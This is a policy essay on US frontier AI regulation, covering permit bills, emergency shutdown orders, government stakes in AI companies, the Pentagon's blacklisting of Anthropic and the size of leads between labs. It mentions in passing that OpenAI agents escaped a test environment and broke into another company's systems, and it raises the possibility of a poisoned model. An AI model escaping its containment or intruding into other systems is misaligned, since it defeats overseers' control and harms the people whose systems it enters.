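In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said this would turn a minimum standard for AI safety rules into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

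The sponsors came back in July with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which sorts developers into three tiers:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They must publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months.
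- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. They must also hire an auditor approved by the Commerce Department, which reports at least every six months.

To build or run a frontier model, a large developer must file a statement naming its main owners and pay a fee. This resembles a permit, but the act gives officials no grounds for refusing a complete statement. Auditors, by contrast, need the government's permission to operate. The department can revoke an auditor's approval if models the auditor verified prove unsafe, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives auditors a reason to be strict even though developers hire them.

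The auditor has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $300 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model could pass. The act does not require the benefits to go to the people who bear the risk.

The secretary of commerce can issue an emergency order to stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model if the secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the secretary needs a new finding to renew a final order. The company can ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. No other federal official could restrict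 a frontier model on these grounds.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company may release its model unless the government can show that an emergency exists. A true permit system would put the burden of proof on the company.

The act would still override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, though more narrowly than the June draft. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, called the act the strongest AI safety proposal so far.

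#### The shutdown-order bill and the Senate draft

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the shutdown-order bill days after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment. A company without a working kill switch could pay up to $2 million a day. The bill would not require approval before release, so it covers only the last step of a permit system.

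The Senate draft comes closest to a permit requirement. Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz negotiated it with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. It would give developers a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The negotiators also discussed letting the secretary of commerce demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). They disagreed about who should run the tests.

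#### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals has become law. S. 2938 has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025, although Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote a year later (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and four of its six sponsors sit on one of them (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

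In mid-September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing another kill-switch bill. Congress had no timetable for a vote on his bill, Hawley's or the Sanders-Casar ban (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Two weeks later, talks on the Senate draft had stalled, and Cruz said his committee could take up the draft only after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

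Bills that have not passed will expire in early January, but similar ones will probably return. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. A bill based on audits and emergency powers looks more likely to pass than a full permit system, because it already has sponsors in both parties and would not delay every release.

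### What developers have proposed

Sam Altman asked for a permit agency in 2023 but later backed away from the idea. In May 2023 Microsoft also proposed permits, both for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them. It wanted developers to tell the government about large training runs in advance.

Anthropic proposed a transparency law in July 2025. It suggested that the law might apply to companies with either annual revenue above about $100 million or annual spending above about $1 billion on research or equipment. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers instead require both high revenue and high spending.

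Anthropic also set a threshold for its own releases. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had to strengthen its safeguards before releasing a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. The policy let the company judge whether a model had reached this threshold. A permit law could use the same threshold but have someone else decide whether a model had reached it.

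More recently, Dario Amodei has called for "strong regulation" to control the pace of AI in democracies. In posts on X reported by Newsweek, he also said he would be open to a verifiable pause if it were global and included China, though he thought that unlikely.

### Would permits protect the leader?

The most common objection to permits is that they would help the companies that already lead, because some of the cost is the same for every applicant. Suppose each permit takes six months and costs $40 million in tests and legal work. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $40 billion a year, but 10% for one that earns $400 million. If the smaller company spends $50 million a month on staff and chips, it also spends $300 million while it waits. The leader can fund itself from sales of its older models and use the new one in its own research.

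Paperwork alone can favor large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% within a week of the EU's privacy law taking effect in 2018. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the overall change had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

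Large companies can also influence the rules. According to Newsweek, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, complained that technology chiefs write the laws that regulate them and fund politicians through political committees. Even without donations, officials may depend on the leading company's engineers to explain what makes a good test, and may end up with tests that suit its models.

Finally, officials can refuse newcomers. From 1950 to 1974 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run a scheduled airline in the United States, received 79 applications to start one and approved none. But the board had to decide whether the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could argue that it didn't. Under the AI proposals, officials would decide whether a model is safe, which gives competitors fewer grounds to object.

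Supporters of permits have three main replies.

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds are high. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said it focuses on only a "handful" of companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Under the act, a challenger with $4 billion in revenue over three years would not need a government-approved auditor, even if its model were as good as the leader's.

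**Exemptions for small developers** keep costs down for newcomers but can leave dangerous models unregulated. DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold for computing power.

If a government laboratory tests every model at its own expense, small companies save money and officials rely less on the leading company. But the laboratory needs its own experts so that it doesn't depend on company employees. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

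These replies help start-ups more than the leader's closest rivals, which are too large to be exempt. A delay before release could also widen the leader's advantage, because its staff can use a new model during the delay, while followers can't learn from the model until it is released.

### A company that releases nothing

A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not affect UberTool, which does not release its model. Unreleased models can also be dangerous. In OpenAI's July incident, one of the models that broke into another company's systems was not yet on sale, so a release permit would have come too late.

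The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but its revenue test leaves a gap. Suppose UberTool spends $3 billion on AI in its first two years and sells nothing. As a frontier developer, it must report serious incidents and obey emergency orders. But because it has no revenue, it doesn't count as a large frontier developer, so it doesn't have to publish a safety plan, hire an auditor or send regular reports on internal use.

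Safe Superintelligence, a real company, has a similar plan. When Ilya Sutskever and two partners founded it in 2024, they said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the company's value at $32 billion and notes that its website had only about 320 words.

UberTool's revenue passes $50 million soon after it starts selling accounting services, and it then has 90 days to comply with most of the rules for large developers. It might still avoid the report that companies publish when they release a model, because the act defines release as making a model available to others, and UberTool's customers receive finished accounts without using the model.

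An emergency order would not stop UberTool from taking over accounting either. The act defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, injuries and property damage, and excludes losses in the value of shares. S. 2938 addresses harm to competition and jobs, but its ban on release would not apply to a model that the company uses only internally.

Congress could close much of the gap by dropping the revenue test, or by requiring a permit before training, as the Sanders-Casar bill would. But a permit before training would require officials to decide before anyone could test the finished model. Requiring approval for each internal version would also be hard to manage, because developers produce new versions constantly. Regular inspections of any company above a computing threshold would be more practical.

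### Building capacity before making rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on building the ability to regulate well later. They oppose a system like drug approval, in which a company must prove that its product is safe before releasing it. They argue that nobody knows what future AI will be able to do, and that rules tend to long outlast the reasons for them. Their example is a 1992 American home audio recording law, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

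They want governments to collect information, hire experts, pay for independent testing and protect employees who report dangers. California's new whistleblower protection covers only some staff, mainly those who work on catastrophic risks. A federal law that covered all staff could be especially useful against a company as secretive as UberTool.

Reporting can take little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government an email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the order it was based on.

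They also want regulators to be able to update definitions. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would not have covered DeepSeek's far cheaper models, which came out a few months later.

The FRONTIER Act is only partly flexible in this way, because officials could raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third of its level each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. A company could then build an equally capable model without coming under the act.

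The strongest argument for preparing early is that hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years. A government that waits for clear proof of danger may have to improvise, as the Commerce Department did in June. But expertise alone would not have solved the department's problem, because officials also needed a suitable legal power. Congress could create a narrow emergency power in advance, with deadlines and a right of appeal, without requiring permits for most releases.

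## When the state takes a stake or takes control

All the permit bills in Congress would leave frontier AI in private hands. A government could instead become the leading company's customer, take a stake in it or take control of it. A government that depends on one company's model for defense has good reason to prefer these options, because they would avoid both the loss of the technology under a ban and the loss of secrecy under forced publication.

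### Six degrees of control

| Form | What the state gains | Who owns the company | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | Use of the product on agreed terms | Its shareholders | The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic |
| Equity stake | A share of the gains, and sometimes a vote | Its shareholders, including the state | Intel, 2025 |
| Compelled priority or service | First place in the queue, or a product the company would rather not supply | Its shareholders | Ventilators from General Motors, 2020 |
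| Secrecy order | Control over what the company may publish | Its shareholders | Secret patent applications |
| Seizure | Temporary command of the company | Its shareholders | Steel mills, 1952 |
| Full ownership | Everything, with no end date | The state | Atomic energy, 1946 |

The order is only rough, because a customer that provides half of a company's revenue may have more influence than a shareholder with 5%. The company can refuse a contract or an offer to buy shares, but the later forms are compulsory, so the government needs a law that authorizes them. It may also have to pay for what it takes, as it might for trade secrets.

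### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In early 2026, a disagreement over contract terms took several of these forms within a few days. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a detailed chronology, most of which neither side disputes.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

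In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on how it used Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that surveillance law predated what AI could do with data about Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

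Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other federal agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

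The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the supply chain risk label is for companies too dangerous to buy from and the Defense Production Act is for companies the country cannot do without. Anthropic refused on February 26.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and has to renew most of it periodically. It gives the president several powers over private companies:

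- to make a company accept a defense order and fill it before other orders;
- to direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities;
- to lend money or promise purchases so that companies produce more;
- to demand information about an industry.

In March 2020 President Trump used the power over orders to press General Motors to make ventilators. In 2023 President Biden used the power to demand information when he told AI developers to report large training runs.

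The act would probably have let the Pentagon put its orders for Claude ahead of everyone else's, but it is less clear that the Pentagon could have changed the terms. Under the act's regulations, a company can turn down a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or wants something the company doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were regular terms. The government could have replied that it was asking for the same product, since the restrictions existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems.

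If the Pentagon also wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks, the company would have had a stronger argument that the retrained model was a new product. No court has settled the question, because Hegseth never carried out his threat. A company that willfully disobeys the act faces a fine of up to $10,000, and its managers could go to prison for up to a year. A judge can also order the company to comply.

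The act fits UberTool poorly. A priority order could put the Pentagon first in line for UberTool's accounting services but might not cover the model that produces the accounts. The president could try to use the power to allocate facilities to direct some of UberTool's data centers to defense work. But those data centers would be of little use to the Pentagon unless the company also let it use the model.

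### The blacklisting and the court cases

On the afternoon of February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He wrote that the company would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

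Taken literally, Hegseth's order could have hurt Anthropic more than losing every government contract, because Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. A government can therefore threaten an AI company's existence by making its suppliers choose between the company and the government as customers, without seizing the company or passing a law.

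The Pentagon formally applied the label on March 3 under two different laws, which sent Anthropic to two courts.

The California case concerned section 3252, a 2010 law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an adversary might use the supplier's product for sabotage. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26, according to Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026).

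On August 27 the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the administration had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. The government's evidence of danger was a four-page memo that an official wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. The official warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the company had no access to the models once it delivered them. The government later argued that Anthropic might poison a future version instead.

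Lin also cited the government's own behavior. The day after the formal decision, the official who had written the memo emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. In April the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity.

**The Washington case** concerned a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense (2026) that some lawyers thought Lin's March order didn't affect the label under this law. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label while it considered the case (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing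 during a conflict.

On September 25 the same court upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the decision a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

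Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

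The rulings so far let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, but don't let it punish Anthropic across the whole economy. Lin herself accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, thinks her decision gave too little weight to what the military needs from a supplier it depends on. In its view, a company may refuse the government's business, but it can't expect to become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

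The dispute would have gone differently if Anthropic had been far ahead. Hegseth could exclude Claude because he had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Excluding UberTool would deprive the military of the best system in the world and leave the company free to sell to others, so an administration would have much more reason to compel service than to blacklist the company. Officials' continued interest in Mythos, while their lawyers were calling its maker a danger, supports this view.

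### Shares for the public

Buying shares is a gentler way for the state to involve itself in a company. The Trump administration did this with Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, in August 2025, when it agreed to take a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants that Intel had been awarded under a 2022 law but had not yet received, so the government turned a subsidy into an investment.

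The Intel stake gave the government little control. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5% of Intel if the company gave up majority ownership of its chip factories, a term meant to discourage a sale. Intel warned investors that having the government as a shareholder could hurt its business abroad.

Two months earlier, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the government had taken veto rights rather than a financial stake. Its single "golden share" lets the president block decisions such as closing certain plants or moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh. A golden share in an AI company could let the government block the sale of its model's weights or a move abroad, but it would give the public no profits.

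In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a Public Wealth Fund (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). Anthropic did not take part, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) noted that Trump and Sanders rarely agree. In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to American public funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026).

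If the leader is worth $2 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $100 billion, or roughly $290 for each American. An antitrust case that halved the company's value would then cost the public $50 billion. The government could still bring the case, but it would share in the profits of the monopoly it was supposed to police. Giving the government shares could therefore protect the company in the same way as the heavy borrowing that *Corporate Cornucopia* recommended, with less risk of bankruptcy.

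A stake also makes a ban less attractive, because it gives the government part of the gains, as taxes do in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. But it doesn't remove the fear of losing power, so a government that feared the company itself would want something stronger than a 5% stake.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 a dispute became public over whether the government had asked AI companies to stop a line of research. On December 3 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography. The agency wanted any further work to be limited to a small team that coordinated with it, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

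Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and much else on the internet. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind cryptography. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

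In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography and had told the government (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses don't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

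The White House promoted the statement the same day. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said cooperation between the companies and the government was essential, and reminded the companies of their commitments under a "White House Accord" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). On December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

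It is uncertain exactly what the agency asked for, but the companies accept that they consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when, and they kept the details secret without any known legal order. VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approved of the handling of the encryption findings.

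The formal tools are weaker than this informal cooperation. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid an inventor to reveal the contents of a patent application, and several thousand such orders are in force. In 1978 the NSA had one issued for a cipher device invented by the computer scientist George Davida, but the agency backed down after protests. An AI company can avoid this law by not applying for a patent. A quiet request is harder to avoid, because the government can hint that refusing might affect the company's contracts or exports. The company cannot appeal against a request in court, and outsiders cannot judge whether the request was wise.

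### The atomic monopoly

The strongest American precedent for state ownership of a technology is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The government had built the atomic bomb in secret during the war, and Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy in peacetime. It created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the army in January 1947.

The act made the commission the owner of nearly all the country's fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of the plants that produced it in quantity. It also barred patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing the material. Information about weapons and about producing or using fissionable material was secret from the moment it was created. A scientist who had never seen a government document and thought of a new bomb design at home could not freely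 tell anyone about it. Anyone who passed on such secrets intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

The Atomic Energy Commission relied on contractors to run its facilities. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. State ownership of AI might look similar, with a company's engineers staying in their offices but working under government orders.

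Secrecy did not preserve the American lead in nuclear weapons for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, helped by spies who had worked inside the wartime project. Britain, which had contributed to that project and was then shut out by the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, tested its own in 1952. Meanwhile, American companies could not own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954.

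Atomic energy was also easier to nationalize than AI would be. The government had paid for the bomb and already owned the factories, so Congress didn't have to take them from investors. No household depended on the product either. Today's AI companies have raised their money privately and have customers all over the world. UberTool is more like the bomb project in that nobody outside the company uses its model, so a government could take the model over without cutting off any customers.

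### The Navy and the founding of RCA

Radio was a private technology when the United States entered the First World War in April 1917. President Woodrow Wilson put the Navy in charge of it. The Navy took over the commercial stations it wanted, and the government shut down amateur ones. To get equipment quickly, the Navy also protected manufacturers from patent claims, so that each could use the best inventions regardless of who owned them.

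When the First World War ended, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to make the Navy's control of radio permanent. He thought stations interfered with one another so much that a single body had to run them all. Amateurs and companies objected, and the bill died in committee.

Naval officers then looked for another way to keep radio in American hands. In 1919 General Electric was negotiating to sell long-distance transmitters to the British-controlled Marconi companies. The officers persuaded it not to sell and encouraged it to form an American company instead. That October, General Electric founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which absorbed Marconi's American business. RCA's rules limited foreigners to 20% of its voting shares, and an admiral attended board meetings as the government's representative.

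AT&T, Westinghouse and the United Fruit Company soon joined the arrangement and shared their radio patents with RCA. The Navy had kept out the British and ended the patent disputes, but this left a group of companies dominating American radio. The Justice Department sued in 1930, and two years later General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to give up their holdings in RCA.

Wilson's takeover therefore ended in a private monopoly. A government that wants a national champion in AI could create a similar one by blocking foreign buyers, arranging patent licenses among a few American companies and putting an official on the champion's board. Later governments might then spend years trying to undo the monopoly.

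### Truman's steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman thought a shortage of steel would endanger the troops, so he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The managers stayed in place but had to follow government orders. The companies sued the same night.

On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. A president can act only under a law or the Constitution, and the Court found that neither allowed the seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents this power in labor disputes. In the concurrence that later courts have used most, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president has the most power when Congress has authorized an action and the least when Congress has opposed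 it. When Congress has been silent, the answer depends more on circumstances.

A president who seized an AI company by decree alone would run into the same problem. But under *Youngstown*, Congress could still pass a law to take over the company and pay its owners, and a president could still use powers that Congress has already granted. For example, an old law on the military draft lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. That law was written for physical goods, so a judge would have to decide whether it covers an AI model.

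The case was also little help to Anthropic, since seizing a factory requires more authority than telling officials what not to buy. The company argued that Trump had no authority to order all agencies to drop its products, but Judge Lin rejected that claim because Anthropic hadn't shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers.

### Is a government project inevitable?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of state control in *Situational Awareness*, an essay he published in June 2024. He expected some form of government project to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He argued that:

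1. AI will soon be powerful enough to decide wars.
2. Start-ups cannot protect such a technology from Chinese spies.
3. Private executives should not command it, and officials will not want them to.
4. Once officials understand this, they will take charge.

He thought the companies might agree to merge their efforts, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He compared their likely relationship with the government to the Pentagon's with contractors such as Lockheed Martin, and did not expect the government simply to confiscate the companies. Carl Shulman reasoned similarly when he predicted, earlier, that a president would nationalize the first company with brain emulations.

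Events since then support much of the argument. AI has found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, officials worry about theft, and Hegseth objected strongly to a private company setting limits on the military. Clayton now leads a White House task force on superintelligence. But no takeover has followed. The argument has a gap between its third and fourth steps, because officials can direct a technology without running the organization that makes it.

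A government can get most of what it wants through contracts, security rules and private requests, while investors keep paying for the research. Buying a company worth $2 trillion, by contrast, would cost about twice what the United States spends on its military in a year. The best researchers might leave for a competitor or another country, and foreign customers would have more reason to fear spying. Congress would probably have to approve the money, and the company's investors, suppliers and employees would lobby against the purchase.

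These reasons weaken as the lead grows. A government can rely on contracts while several companies compete for its business, but a company like UberTool could refuse any terms it disliked. It could also resist a purchase for longer, since it wouldn't need the government's money or business. Full state control therefore looks most likely in a war or after a serious accident, when one company has something that officials believe they can't get elsewhere. Otherwise, the contractor model that Aschenbrenner described seems more likely than nationalization.

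### The case for and against public ownership

People on the left usually want public ownership for economic rather than military reasons. Public money paid for much of the early research on AI, and the models learned from text that millions of people wrote. If AI is a natural monopoly, the public may prefer owning the company to paying whatever it charges. And if AI replaces a large share of human work, people will need an income that doesn't depend on wages. Alaska already pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue.

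Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes in large companies against critics in both parties, who they think overlook the civic benefits. Narechania and Sitaraman more modestly propose publicly owned alternatives. A government could build its own computing centers and models without taking over anyone else's, and people who distrusted the leader could use those instead. But a public model would put competitive pressure on the leader only if it were nearly as good, and no public laboratory today could match a company with UberTool's lead.

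Adam Thierer, a critic of technology regulation, responded to the new proposals in June 2026 in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He sees them as the latest of many, because he says every major technological revolution, particularly in communications, has led to demands that the government manage or own the technology for the sake of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth.

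Taking over a dominant company need not make it less dominant, as the history of American telephones shows. The government took over the network in August 1918 and returned it a year later. In a 1994 paper, Thierer described how long-distance rates rose by 20% within months and AT&T emerged stronger than before. But a single year in wartime, when most prices were rising, is weak evidence about public ownership in general.

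The Anthropic dispute also strengthens the case against a government stake, because an administration that would order a boycott of a company for its public criticism might use its shares to reward friends or choose executives. A non-voting stake held by an independent fund would reduce this danger, but it would give up most of the democratic control that supporters on the left want.

### Moving power instead of ending it

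Nationalizing a company like UberTool would give control of its technology to people whom voters can replace. But it would also add the most capable AI to the powers a government already has, which would concentrate power more than leaving the AI with the company.

Officials depend on other people, and this has often limited what they can do. A ruler who wants to spy on everyone needs thousands of people to read the reports, and some of them may refuse or talk to journalists. In a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove this limit by letting leaders replace soldiers and civil servants with systems that obey. Losing that limit matters most for the two uses that Anthropic refused, mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

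Congress tried to divide power over atomic energy by putting the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge instead of the army, and by giving a committee of nine senators and nine representatives the right to know what the commission was doing. This protected against a military takeover better than it protected against the commission's own conflict of interest. The commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and by the early 1970s critics thought it was neglecting safety. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. A government that owned the leading AI company would face the same conflict when it had to decide whether the company's next model was safe.

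In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, both sides had a reasonable complaint. AFPI was right that voters never chose Amodei to set limits on the military. But without those limits, only existing laws would restrict the military, and Congress wrote many of them before AI could search everyone's records at once. Congress could put limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, with inspectors who can see classified systems and courts that can enforce the limits. These limits would apply whether a private company, a contractor or the state owned the model.

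## Whether any response would come in time

A state can ban, inspect or take over an AI company only if officials know that the company is far ahead, and only while they can still enforce an order against it. The leading developers seem to be months apart, while a large antitrust case takes years. How much that matters depends on how fast the leader's research moves in the meantime.

### How large leads are now

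In October 2026, the best models from four companies scored within five points of each other on an index from Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot at 55, and the best models from OpenAI and Google at 53.

Researchers usually measure the gap between closed and open-weight models by taking an open-weight model's score and finding the date when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026) did this for December 3 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

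The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, using an index that combines many tests. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If it instead required the open-weight model to score higher, the gap would be six months. Epoch AI has made a similar comparison of Chinese and American models.

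Two government bodies tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the long attack. CAISI, an American government testing center, rated its overall ability equal to that of a model from December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later measurement of hacking ability, from October.

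| Measurement | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
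| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 |

Public tests probably understate how far followers are behind the leader, because developers can train their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests whose questions are secret.

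### The part of the lead that nobody measures

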